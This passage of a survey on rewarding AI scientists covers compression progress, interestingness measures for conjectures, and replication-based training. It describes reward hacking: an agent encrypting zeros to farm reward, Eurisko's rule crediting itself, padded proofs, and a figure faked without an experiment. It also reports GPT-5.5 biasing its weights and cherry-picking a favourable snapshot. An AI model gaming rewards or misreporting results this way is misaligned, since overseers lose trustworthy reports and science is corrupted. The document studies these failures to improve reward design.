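$$2^{-(t-m)+O(\log n)}$$

where $n$ is the length of the string. Each extra bit of stagnation roughly halves the chance. The $O(\log n)$ term stands for a correction that could be substantial, so the formula describes how fast the chance declines rather than its exact value. The number and size of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter, provided they are not tiny. This differs from many practical methods, which favour the task with the largest recent improvement.

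The result depends on which strings the world is likely to contain, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three assumptions, or priors, about this. The Length Prior assumes that the string is typed at random, so it favours short strings. The Algorithmic Prior assumes that a program that prints the string is typed at random, so it favours strings that short programs can print. The Speed Prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run.

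If $k$ is the length of the best description so far, a further drop in length is about $k-t-1$ times as likely under the Algorithmic Prior as under the Length Prior, and the expected progress is about $\tfrac14(k-t-1)(k-t)$ times as large. With $k-t=101$, these factors are 100 and about 2,500. Under the Speed Prior, the chance of another drop is close to zero, because any good explanation would be quick to compute and the agent would already have found it. An earlier version of the work, *Position* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), stresses that predictability is highly sensitive to the choice of prior.

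These theorems use the Busy Beaver function to convert complexity into running time. The function gives the longest time that a halting program of a given length can run. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so most of the running times in the theorems are physically impossible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ran every short program for up to 100,000 steps in three simple but universal models of computation.

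| System | How it computes | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag | Removes symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end | 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Updates a row of cells according to each cell's neighbours | 34 million |
| Brainfuck | Runs a programming language with very few instructions | 2.3 billion |

In all three, the average remaining progress shrank as the time since the last breakthrough grew, and it was higher under the Algorithmic Prior than under the Length Prior. Under the Speed Prior, it was higher than the theory predicted, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

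The tests support the simple rule of working on whatever produced a breakthrough most recently. But they used the outputs of tiny programs, which are very different from scientific data. For subjects such as biology or climate, where each discovery exposes new puzzles, Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect a long record of progress to be a better guide than the date of the last success. The rule could also steer an agent away from old problems on which progress has stalled, as it had on the Riemann hypothesis until 2026.

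### The encryption objection

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI, because it would motivate the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky, in *Unforeseen maximum*, recalls objecting in the question period that it would instead motivate the AI to build devices that encrypt very regular streams of 1s and 0s with random secret keys and then reveal the keys to the AI.

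Suppose a device chooses a random 256-bit key, encrypts a million zeros and displays the result. Without the key, the output looks like noise, and the agent needs about a million bits to store it. Once the device displays the key, the agent can replace the whole record with the key, a program for the cipher and an instruction to encrypt a million zeros. If the program and the instruction take 5,000 bits, the agent saves about 995,000 bits, roughly 200 times the reward for the law in the earlier example. The reward is slightly larger in later rounds because the agent already has the cipher program and needs only a new key. The agent can repeat this as fast as the device runs, while learning only a series of random numbers.

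The fixes for the noisy-TV problem do not help here, because they reject data that the agent can never learn to predict, and the encrypted zeros become perfectly predictable once the key appears. Bhaskara and Wang's exact formula, before the critic approximates it, would give almost the maximum reward, because the error is high at the first visit and can fall to zero by the end.

A short description of the encrypted stream already existed, and an agent with unlimited computing power could have found it by trying every key. The reward comes from the gap between the shortest description and the best one that a limited agent can find. In nature, closing such a gap usually takes a discovery. A cipher creates a huge gap with almost no effort, and the key closes it instantly. In 2009 this required imagining an AI that builds gadgets, but an agent that can run its own code would need only a short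 program.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of failure an unforeseen maximum. Let $U$ be the formula that the designer writes and $V$ the designer's real standard of value. The designer thinks of some options, sees that doing science has the highest $U$ among them, and notes that it also has a high $V$. But the agent searches a larger set, which contains an option such as the encryption device with

$$U(\text{device})>U(\text{science}),\qquad V(\text{device})\ll V(\text{science})$$

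Showing that good behaviour maximises $U$ requires an argument about every option open to the agent, not just examples of good behaviour that scores well. Yudkowsky suggests that people are also poor at finding the exceptions because they search for sensible, attractive plans, which excludes plans like encrypting zeros. Testing may also miss the problem, since an agent too weak to build the device would keep doing something like science until it became more capable.

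The objection refutes the claim that a powerful optimiser could safely have compression progress as its only goal. Compression progress may still be a useful reward for a weak agent or a good description of human curiosity.

### Testing the repairs

Schmidhuber had already suggested changing the formula to penalize computing time by adding the logarithm of the running time to the description length. If decryption takes ten million steps, this adds about 23 bits, which makes no practical difference to a reward of nearly a million.

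Replacing compression progress with information gain helps more. An ideal reasoner who knows how the device works is uncertain only about the key, so each round can yield at most 256 bits. But an agent could still collect reward by tossing coins inside sealed boxes and opening them one at a time. The coin in the earlier example yielded no information because neither hypothesis concerned it. If the agent is allowed to choose its own hypotheses, it can choose "the coin in this box shows heads" and gain one bit by opening the box.

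The designer could also restrict which data count. A ban on encrypted data would still allow pseudorandom number generators, which produce long, random-looking sequences from a short secret seed. After a ban, the next-best option is often similar to the banned one, a pattern Yudkowsky calls the "nearest unblocked strategy". Excluding all data from devices that the agent built would rule out most experiments, since scientists build their own instruments. The agent could also still collect other people's encrypted messages and try to obtain the keys.

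A fixed archive of scientific measurements would prevent the agent from manufacturing data. However, the agent would have no reason to make new observations, and its reward would run out once it had compressed the archive as far as it could.

A better version would let the agent run any experiment but reward it only for better predictions of new measurements it cannot influence, such as next month's readings from a set of telescopes and hospital laboratories. Finding a key that unlocks one stream of zeros would then earn nothing, while finding a real law would keep earning reward. The designer would still have to keep the agent away from the instruments and their records. The agent would also earn nothing for knowledge that does not help predict those measurements, so the designer would again be deciding which questions matter.

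## Rewarding interesting conjectures and theories

Pure mathematics has no observational data, such as telescope readings or hospital records, for an agent to predict, so an agent that chooses its own questions needs another way to tell whether a result is worth having. Truth isn't enough, because a machine can list everything that follows from a set of axioms, and almost nothing on the list would interest a mathematician. Early researchers in automated reasoning nicknamed this way of listing theorems the British Museum algorithm. The theorems that Barkeshli and colleagues made by joining old ones with "and" are also true but of little interest.

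### The Automated Mathematician

In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to write a set of rules for what makes a concept interesting. His program, the Automated Mathematician (AM), represented each concept as a short Lisp program. For example, it represented the equality of two numbers as a program that tested whether two lists had the same length. AM made new concepts by altering old programs. It kept an agenda of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it, and always carried out the task with the highest priority.

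AM used 243 rules of thumb to set its priorities (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*). One was to look at the extreme cases of a function. Applying this rule to the function that lists a number's divisors led AM to numbers with very few divisors, and so to the primes. AM also conjectured that every whole number has only one factorisation into primes.

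AM produced little of value after these early successes. Lenat later explained that Lisp's basic operations are close to elementary mathematics, so small changes to short Lisp programs often gave meaningful concepts, while changes to longer programs mostly gave nonsense. AM also could not change its rules, which Lenat had written with sets in mind, so they offered less and less guidance as it moved on to numbers.

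Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could modify its own rules and scored each rule on the discoveries it contributed to. One rule reached nearly the maximum score by adding itself to the list of discoverers after other rules had produced something valuable.

### Conjectures that are hard but provable

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) measures how interesting a conjecture is relative to the agent's current ability, instead of by a fixed list. Its system, Minimo, starts with a set of axioms and a randomly initialised language model. The model writes conjectures and also guides the search for their proofs. At each word, a filter allows only continuations that can still become a well-formed statement, so even the untrained model writes grammatical conjectures.

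The aim is to propose statements that the agent can prove, but only just. When a search succeeds, Minimo measures the difficulty of the conjecture $c$ by how unlikely the policy was to choose the steps of the proof:

$$d(c)=-\sum_i \log_2 \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

A proof with five steps, each of which the policy chooses half the time, has a difficulty of 5 bits. If training raises the probability of each step to 90%, the difficulty falls to 0.76 bits, and the agent has to look for something harder.

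Minimo labels the hardest 10% of proved conjectures "hard", the easiest 50% "trivial" and the rest "easy". It trains the model to write a statement that matches a given label, then prompts it for hard ones in the next batch. This pushes the model toward harder conjectures, as a numerical reward for difficulty would, but does so by having the model imitate its own hardest examples.

At first Minimo proved only 10% to 20% of its conjectures, which left it little to learn from. Poesia and colleagues therefore also collected the statements it proved by accident during failed searches. For example, while searching for a proof of the false statement 2 + 1 = 0, Minimo may prove 2 + 1 = 3, which it then treats as the statement it had set out to prove. Without this step, the conjectures it could prove all became easy.

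Each agent trained for five rounds of 200 conjectures. The table gives the number of steps in the proofs of its conjectures.

| Subject | Average, early | Average, late | Longest, early | Longest, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5.00 | 4 | 9 |

Practicing on problems they had created themselves also made the agents better at proving theorems that people had chosen. These were 35 theorems from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches formal arithmetic, and the agents had not trained on any of them.

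In group theory, one of Minimo's early conjectures was $e = e$, where $e$ is the element that changes nothing when multiplied. The conjecture with the longest proof in the last round was that if $e=(g^{-1})^2$, then $e^2 = e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$. It takes nine steps to prove and is hardly more interesting than $e=e$. Minimo cannot add lemmas or definitions to its starting axioms, so the easiest way to make a statement harder is to make it longer. A growing library of lemmas and definitions would allow deeper conjectures, but the reward would still not distinguish a deep theorem from a tedious calculation of the same difficulty.

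### A small library with a long reach

Bengio and Whitammer (2024), in *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician*, propose judging a theorem by what it adds to a library. A good library is short, but many provable statements lie within a few steps of it. They describe this in words, and a simple formula for it is

$$U(T)=N_k(T)-\lambda\,L(T)$$

where $N_k(T)$ is the number of provable statements within $k$ steps of library $T$, $L(T)$ is the library's length in bits, and $\lambda$ sets the price of a bit. The table compares three possible additions, with $k=3$ and $\lambda=0.1$.

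| Addition | Length | New statements within three steps | Statements per bit | Change in $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A useful lemma | 40 bits | 200 | 5 | +196 |
| Ten unrelated facts joined by "and" | 400 bits | 10 | 0.025 | −30 |
| A rewording of the same lemma, once the library has it | 40 bits | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Here the lemma is worth 200 times as much per bit as the bundle, and the rewording has negative net value, whereas a reward for each new proof would score all three equally. Minimo's padded conjecture would also score poorly here, because the padding adds bits without bringing any result closer.

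The weak point is $N_k$. If every provable statement counts equally, a library of 1,000 theorems gains at least 1,000 nearby statements from almost any new theorem $t$: "$t$ and theorem 1", "$t$ and theorem 2" and so on. To prevent this, someone has to choose which statements count. A related measure is how well a learner trained on the library can guess whether unseen statements are provable. Bengio and Whitammer suggest testing this on theorems held back from Mathlib or on statements chosen for their teaching value, but either choice brings human judgement back into the objective.

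The same essay connects usefulness with surprise. Before searching for a proof, an agent can estimate how much it would learn from the answer. If it assigns a conjecture a 50% chance of being true, settling it provides 1 bit of information. At 99%, settling it provides about 0.08 bits on average. But a question can be uncertain and still not matter. Learning whether the trillionth digit of some constant is even provides a full bit, as did each coin in a sealed box.

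Bengio and Whitammer would also train the agent to sample conjectures in proportion to their reward instead of searching only for the best one, which keeps the output varied. If two conjectures had rewards of 3 and 1, the agent would propose the first 75% of the time and the second 25%.

The essay contains no experiments, and Bengio and Whitammer concede that the full objective takes too much computation to evaluate. They suggest approximations, such as counting how often later proofs use a theorem.

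### Evolving a measure of interest

Tsoukalas and colleagues used a search program to write the measure of interestingness. Their environment, FERMAT, has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, and an automated prover tries to settle the conjectures. One rule adds "there exists", turning the relation "$x$ times $z$ equals $y$" into "there exists a $z$ such that $x$ times $z$ equals $y$", which means that $x$ divides $y$.

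An interest function $I(m,S)$ is a short Python program that scores a new item $m$ given everything in the current theory $S$. The agent uses the scores to choose what to develop next. To score the interest functions themselves, Tsoukalas and colleagues drew up a list $\mathcal{E}$ of 180 known definitions, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook, and a similar list of 67 for a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements. The agent earns 1 each time it produces an item on the list, and the best interest function is the one that leads to the most such discoveries:

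$$I^*=\arg\max_I\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_I}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_{\mathcal{E}}(S_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_I$ is the policy that follows $I$, $\tau$ is one run of it, and $R_{\mathcal{E}}$ is 1 for an item on the list and 0 for anything else. An item that isn't on the list can therefore have a high $I$ if developing it tends to lead to listed items. The interest function guides the policy at every step, whereas rewards from the list are too rare to do so.

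In EvoAbstract, GPT-4o-mini wrote variations on the best interest functions found so far. Every few rounds, it also picked out useful pieces of code for later programs to reuse. The table gives the average number of listed items found in a 60-second run.

| Guide | From zero and "add one" | From basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Prefer concepts built in few steps | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
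| Five hand-written measures, equally weighted | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Best of 64 programs GPT-4o wrote without evolution | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Evolution without reusable pieces | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The hand-written measures come from HR, a discovery program from around 2000. The one that just favors simplicity did best, and averaging it with the others gave worse results. Starting from basic arithmetic, evolution more than doubled the simplicity measure's score. It is unclear whether the reusable pieces helped, because results varied a lot between EvoAbstract's four runs.

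With the evolved functions, the agent found addition, multiplication and divisibility when it started from zero and "add one", and powers and primes when it started from arithmetic. The best result still covers only about 13% of the number theory list. The agent found few of the listed conjectures, and the best-scoring function rated equality so highly that the agent produced many redundant statements. By the time the agent found the primes, the theory had grown so large that useful steps involving them were hard to pick out.

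The same lists guided the evolution and supplied the final scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether an interest function that rediscovers old concepts would also favour good new ones. In training, a valuable concept missing from the lists would earn no reward unless it led to something on them.

### Short statements with long proofs

Other measures need no list of approved concepts. In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that people value the part of mathematics that definitions can shorten. Each theorem or definition in Mathlib has a written length, counted in words and symbols, and a full length. The full length is the number of basic symbols left after repeatedly replacing terms with their definitions until no defined terms remain. It roughly doubles with each layer of definitions, up to about $10^{104}$ symbols, while the median written length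 stays between about 50 and 120 at most depths.

Aksenov and colleagues turn this observation into two scores. If $S$ is a theorem's statement, $B$ its proof, $W$ the written length and $F$ the full length, then

$$T_0=\frac{F(S)+F(B)}{W(S)+W(B)},\qquad I_0=\frac{W(B)}{W(S)}$$

$T_0$ measures how much the library's definitions shorten the theorem and its proof. $I_0$ is the proof's length divided by the statement's. A theorem with a 20-symbol statement and a 400-symbol proof that together expand to 4.2 billion basic symbols has a $T_0$ of 10 million and an $I_0$ of 20. Both scores depend only on the theorem and the library, whereas compression progress depends on what an agent has just learned.

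$T_0$ rewards abstraction for its own sake. One entry in Mathlib's topology files is an abbreviation seven symbols long that expands to about $10^{48}$ symbols. An agent could get enormous scores by writing trivial remarks about very abstract objects.

$I_0$ favours short statements with long proofs. This fits Fermat's Last Theorem, but Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, gives exceptions in both directions. A brief claim may need many pages of routine calculation without being interesting, whereas Euclid proved in a few lines that there are infinitely many primes. Aksenov and colleagues themselves describe an unlimited supply of exceptions, namely the theorems, one for each number $k$, that a given formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than $k$ symbols. If the system is consistent and rich enough, its shortest proof of such a theorem has length at least of order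 $\sqrt{k}$. With $k=10^{12}$, the statement is still short, but the proof needs roughly a million symbols. Increasing $k$ raises the score, although nobody would want more than one theorem of this kind.

To favour theorems that support other mathematics, Aksenov and colleagues propose a version of PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. An imaginary reader moves around the library. From entry $u$, the reader next visits entry $v$ with probability

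$$P(u\to v)=\alpha\,\frac{n(u,v)}{\sum_x n(u,x)}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{J_0(v)}{\sum_x J_0(x)}$$

where $n(u,v)$ is the number of times $u$ refers to $v$, and $J_0$ is a weighted average of $T_0$ and $I_0$ after putting them on similar scales. With probability $\alpha$, the reader follows a reference to something that $u$ depends on. Otherwise, the reader jumps to an entry chosen in proportion to $J_0$. An entry's score is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run, so a lemma that many high-scoring theorems rely on does well.

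This helps, but a useless theorem with an extreme $J_0$ still receives most of the jumps. Aksenov and colleagues note that $\alpha$ needs tuning to keep the scores from concentrating on such theorems or on the axioms. They did not test whether any of these scores agree with human judgements of what is interesting.

### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff ran a test of that kind in November 2026, using theorems that mathematicians had already singled out. Contributors to Mathlib begin each file with notes that may list its main results, and 3,205 theorems appear in such notes ("marked"). Others appear on one of four curated lists, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems ("listed"). A further 1,684 have a name, such as Fermat's little theorem ("named"). The three groups overlap very little, so they are nearly separate tests.

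For each theorem, Gangloff computed features that are available as soon as somebody has proved it. They include the length of the statement and proof, the depth of the chain of earlier results behind it, the variety of subfields those results come from, and how much the theorem resembles earlier ones. The model then combines them:

$$P(\text{selected})=\sigma\big(b+w\cdot\varphi(x)\big)$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the list of features, each ranked against other theorems in the same subfield. The weights are $w$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Gangloff fitted the weights on some files and tested them on others.

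The measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random selected theorem above an unselected one from the same subfield. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much later proofs use the theorem | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Proof length relative to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Depth of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
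| Language model shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features available at the time of proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| All those features and the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The ratio of proof to statement, which is close to $I_0$, is informative, but it does worse than depth alone and much worse than the full set. Adding later use to the full set changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003. This is evidence against rewarding a theorem for how often later proofs use it, at least if the aim is to match these choices, and it means an agent would not have to wait to see whether a theorem turns out to be useful.

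The language model, Qwen2.5-32B, released in 2024, rated how significant mathematicians would find each result. When given the proof as well as the statement, it matched the features on marked and named theorems and beat them by 0.045 on listed ones. Gangloff attributes this lead to the model's knowledge of the results that people teach and survey. A current model might do better. Adding the features to Qwen's ratings still improved the predictions for all three groups, so the features and ratings capture partly different information.

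#### One taste or many?

If every group of mathematicians valued different things, a designer would have to decide whose taste to reward. Gangloff fitted one set of weights, $w_0$, to all three kinds of selection and measured how much of each group's own predictive signal it kept:

$$s=\frac{\text{AUROC}(w_0)-0.5}{\text{AUROC}(w_{\text{own}})-0.5}$$

For marked theorems, the shared weights gave 0.758 and the group's own weights gave 0.783, so $s = 0.258/0.283 \approx 91\%$. For named and listed theorems, $s$ was 98% and 99%. Giving each subfield, such as algebra or probability, its own weights made the predictions slightly worse. Individual authors had stable preferences of their own, but these were small compared with the shared part.

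The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, that rest on a deep chain of results from several subfields, and that differ from earlier theorems. They penalize surprising wording, as measured by a language model. This doesn't contradict Bengio and Whitammer, who are concerned with surprise about whether a statement is true.

The agreement extends partly beyond Mathlib. On the list of 100 theorems in Metamath, another formal library, weights fitted to Mathlib had an AUROC of 0.769, against 0.778 for weights fitted to Metamath. But the Mathlib weights ranked Metamath's elementary named laws, such as the commutative law, below ordinary results. The features were also tested on 20,144 ordinary papers, which lack formal proofs. There, proof features predicted which results authors put in their introductions with an AUROC of only 0.626, and the language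 model reached 0.669.

### From past choices to new concepts

Gangloff's evidence supports using past selections as part of a reward, because weights fitted to them also predict later selections. Models trained on earlier versions of the curated lists ranked the theorems not yet listed. The theorems that curators added within the next two and a half years had a median rank at about the 88th percentile. Both the features and the language model also did better on papers posted after the language models' release than on older ones, so they were not relying on memory of the papers.

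However, an agent that produces theorems in bulk needs more precision than these figures show. If it proves 10,000 theorems and 100 deserve attention, an AUROC of 0.78 means that, on average, about 2,200 dull theorems rank above each good one.

The measurements also come from people who were not trying to raise the score. An agent in training would try to, and it could succeed by taking a detour through a distant subfield, adding unnecessary layers of lemmas or writing a long proof where a short one exists. A designer could measure the shortest proof that a strong prover finds instead of the agent's own proof, but then the score would depend partly on the prover's weaknesses.

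Agents are also likely to produce many versions of the same theorem, and the features are poor at choosing between them. Gangloff had a language model write duller versions of 1,467 selected results, such as special cases and weaker statements. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features put the real theorem first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% by chance. Most of that gain came from recognising how the language model wrote each kind of variant. Weights fitted without examples of one kind did little better than chance on that kind.

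New concepts are harder still to reward because they enter mathematics as definitions, and a definition's value lies mostly in theorems that don't exist yet when the agent has to decide whether to keep it. Mathlib's notes list 2,735 of its 43,306 definitions as main definitions. The features available when somebody writes a definition predicted these choices with an AUROC of only 0.609, compared with 0.549 for the language model. Weights learned from theorems were close to chance, at 0.522. Later use was the best predictor, at 0.677, although it had added nothing for theorems.

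Gangloff suggests that an agent could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use. The agent could then make the definition look useful by writing any number of theorems that mention it. A safer measure would count only how much the definition helps with problems that come from outside the agent. If a 50-symbol definition shortens the proofs of 100 such problems by 10 symbols each, it saves 950 symbols overall, and writing more theorems about it would not raise that figure.

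#### Concepts without a measure of interest

Aggarwal and colleagues leave interestingness out of the reward. Their test case comes from the history of topology. In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that every polyhedron with $V$ vertices, $E$ edges and $F$ faces satisfies $V-E+F=2$. Polyhedra with a hole through them, like a picture frame, turned out to be exceptions. Mathematicians eventually explained these exceptions with homology, an algebraic way of counting holes. One of its basic quantities, the Betti number $b_1$, is 0 for a sphere and 2 for a torus, the surface of a ring. For a closed, connected surface with two sides, $b_1=0$ implies $V-E+F=2$.

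A conjecturing agent controls a program that fits formulas to data on spheres and tori, and an opposing sceptical agent chooses which surfaces it sees. The conjecturer earns a large reward when an automated prover proves its statement and the statement passes some checks for triviality, and a small reward for longer statements. The sceptic loses as much as the conjecturer gains from a proof. The reward does not refer to holes or the Euler characteristic, $V-E+F$.

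The full system found a statement connecting the two ideas. Aggarwal and colleagues then removed parts of it to see which mattered.

| Version | Statements with $V-E+F$ | Statements with $b_1$ | Proved statements with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula fitting alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No reward for proof | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| No sceptical agent | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Full system | 2.5% | 5.7% | 12.7% |

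Rewarding proof made little difference to how often the system found Euler's formula, which is a pattern in the data, but it made $b_1$ considerably more common. Historically, mathematicians also developed the idea behind $b_1$ while trying to explain the pattern and prove things about it.

Aggarwal and colleagues also gave the sphere and torus data to leading language models as a table of numbers and asked for an interesting formula. Across six prompts, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised homology in 12 of 60 attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in none. With a strong hint about "invariants of shape", Fable succeeded in all ten attempts and Astra in one. The models had studied homology and only had to recognise it, so great skill at solving problems evidently doesn't guarantee the ability to recognise the concept behind a set of data. These results are only loosely comparable with those of the two-agent system,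 which had a different task and a vocabulary chosen to suit that task.

That vocabulary contributed much to the result. The designers supplied the sizes, ranks and nullities of the matrices that describe each surface, and $b_1$ is one of the nullities minus one of the ranks. The system also could not identify which of its formulas mattered. About 94% of its statements did not contain $b_1$, and the researchers, who already knew the history, picked out the ones that did.

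## Rewarding replication and experiment

In the empirical sciences a conjecture has to agree with observations, so the reward for an AI scientist must depend on experiments at some point. Experiments are a much worse source of rewards than proof checkers. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li et al., 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a program can check a candidate with almost no effort, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar et al., 2026) gives an example from materials science, where calculating whether a new crystal is stable takes hours and yields only a proxy for stability. Trying to make the crystal can take months, and someone must then interpret the result before it counts as evidence.

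Noise makes the reward misleading as well as slow. Suppose 5% of candidate drugs work, and a laboratory test is positive for 80% of those that work and 10% of those that don't. Only about 30% of the positive results come from drugs that work, so an agent that earns 1 for each positive result gets most of its reward for useless drugs. Among drugs that test positive a second time, the share that work rises to 77% if the errors are independent. But some compounds interfere with the test itself and would produce a false positive every time.

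A project can also involve hundreds of decisions over several weeks and end in a single reward. GRPO gives every word equal credit, so it rewards a careless mistake on the first day as much as the measurement that later rescued the project. Designers have therefore looked for research tasks with quicker and more detailed feedback, including tasks drawn from completed research.

### Replica and Faraday

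In August 2026 the company Inherent released Replica, a set of tasks in which an agent must reproduce a figure from a research paper without seeing the figure. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. They trained an agent called Faraday on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers and held back the other 68, from papers that apply AI to other sciences, for testing.

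The agent gets one hour, internet access, a seventh of an Nvidia H200 chip and the paper with the figure removed. The original experiment often used far more computing power, so the agent has to design a smaller one that still tests the same claim.

No simple program can decide whether a scaled-down experiment is a fair replication, so Falck and colleagues use a grader with a rubric. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate rubric for each task without seeing the original figure, so that the criteria don't focus on details such as axis ranges. The agent never sees the rubric. The grader is OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5. It has the original figure and the agent's whole workspace, and can spend ten minutes reading and rerunning the code. It gives a mark between 0 and 1 on each of five criteria, and the reward is their average. The marks below are invented examples for an honest small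 experiment and for a program that draws the expected curve without running any experiment.

| Criterion | Honest small experiment | Curve drawn without an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to the original figure | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Support for the paper's claim | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Faithful implementation of the experiment | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Good use of the computing budget | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Scientific integrity | 1.0 | 0.0 |
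| Reward | 0.82 | 0.30 |

The fake scores badly only because the grader detects it. A grader shown only the finished figure would give the fake a higher score than the honest experiment.

To deal with the long chain of decisions, the grader also assigns each turn $k$ of the attempt a weight $u_k$. Training scales the weights so that they average 1 over all the tokens in the attempt:

$$\frac{n_1u_1+n_2u_2+\dots}{n_1+n_2+\dots}=1$$

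with $n_k$ tokens in turn $k$. It then multiplies the GRPO advantage of the words in each turn by that turn's weight. Suppose an attempt has turns of 100, 300 and 600 tokens, and the grader thinks that each word of the opening turn, which contains the key design choice, deserves three times the credit of a word in the others. The scaled weights are 2.5, 0.83 and 0.83. If the attempt's advantage is +1.2, the words of the opening turn get +3.0 and the rest get +1.0. During training, Falck and colleagues averaged three runs of the grader to reduce noise.

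### How well Faraday did

Faraday is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. It plans the research and hands most of the programming to Codex, whose underlying model has an estimated 5 trillion parameters. On its training tasks, Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 73% of the time. On the held-out tasks it beat both 60% of the time, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Before reinforcement learning, the same small model with the same coding tool was the weakest agent in the comparison. Falck and colleagues also optimised GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds, but this barely narrowed the gap.

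One task was to train a small network to produce a rhythmic signal. When training failed, Faraday's coding tool started setting the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a training recipe that worked. GPT-5.5, working on its own, chose starting weights that pushed the network toward the answer, then picked a favourable snapshot to report.

The scores come from the kind of grader that Faraday trained against, so some of the lead could reflect the grader's biases. To check the grader, Falck and colleagues had 20 researchers with completed or ongoing PhDs rank sets of attempts. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, two rankings put a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs in the same order.

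| Comparison | $\tau$ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric grader | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two human experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric grader and a human expert | 0.19 | 60% |
| Grader with one general instruction and a human expert | 0.15 | 58% |

These are hard cases, because Falck and colleagues chose attempts on which the two graders disagreed. Even so, the grader agreed with itself far more than with people. Consistency makes the reward less noisy, but training will also reliably reinforce the grader's mistakes. In another study, people compared 41 of Faraday's attempts with those of its two rivals and preferred Faraday's to both in 29 cases. The grader had already judged all 41 much better than the rivals' attempts, so the study doesn't show that people prefer Faraday's work on average.

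### What replication teaches

A published paper leaves out most of the choices and failures behind its results, so an agent that replicates it has to work out the missing details by experiment. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Inherent, 2026), a short summary of the work, gives the example of the physicist Michael Faraday, who repeated other people's experiments for a review of electromagnetism in 1821 and invented the electric motor in the process. Discovery also needs the skills that Replica rewards, such as designing a fair test on a small budget and repairing a broken experiment without faking its outcome.

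An agent replicating a paper starts with the question, the method and the claim. It knows roughly what a successful result looks like, whereas a researcher with a new idea doesn't know whether the effect exists.

The reward also favours agreement with the paper. Suppose a published claim is false, and an agent runs the experiment perfectly and finds no effect. If it gets no marks for resemblance or for supporting the claim, but full marks on the other three criteria, its reward is 0.6. An agent that adjusts the experiment until the effect appears could earn up to 1 if the grader doesn't notice. This matters less for the well-known results in Replica, most of which are probably sound, but it would be a serious problem for an agent meant to find out which papers are wrong. A designer could add papers with known errors and reward the agent for exposing them.

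To get closer to discovery, Falck and colleagues had Claude invent 20 variations on existing papers, each with a new data set or a new claim. The grader preferred Faraday's work to GPT-5.5's on 19 of them. But nobody had checked the grader on such tasks, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, or knew whether the invented claims were true.

### Feynman-0 Flash and simulated laboratories

A program can check the outcomes of some research tasks. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (December 2026) describes a model trained on research tasks written by physicists, with rewards from automatic tests. The model is based on GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model with 320 billion parameters.

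| Test | GLM-5.3-Flash | Feynman-0 Flash | Best model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierPhysics | 1.5% | 7.1% | 33.3% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 4.8% | 10.0% | 78.1% |

The 7.1% score on FrontierPhysics, BenchFlow's own test of complete physics projects, represents only 4 tasks out of 56, so the true success rate could plausibly be from 3% to 17%. The conditions of the Terminal-Bench-Science comparison also favour the new model, which had 24 hours per task to the baseline's 8 and used different software. More encouragingly, Feynman-0 Flash solved six Terminal-Bench-Science tasks that its predecessor failed in BenchFlow's own run, five of them outside physics.

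Automatic tests cover only part of what makes research good. To pass a task in *FrontierPhysics* (2026), an agent must pass the tests and satisfy the essential items of a rubric written by experts. A manual review found that leading agents mostly failed because their reasoning was loose and their expert intuition was weak, and less often because they lacked knowledge or made mistakes in execution.

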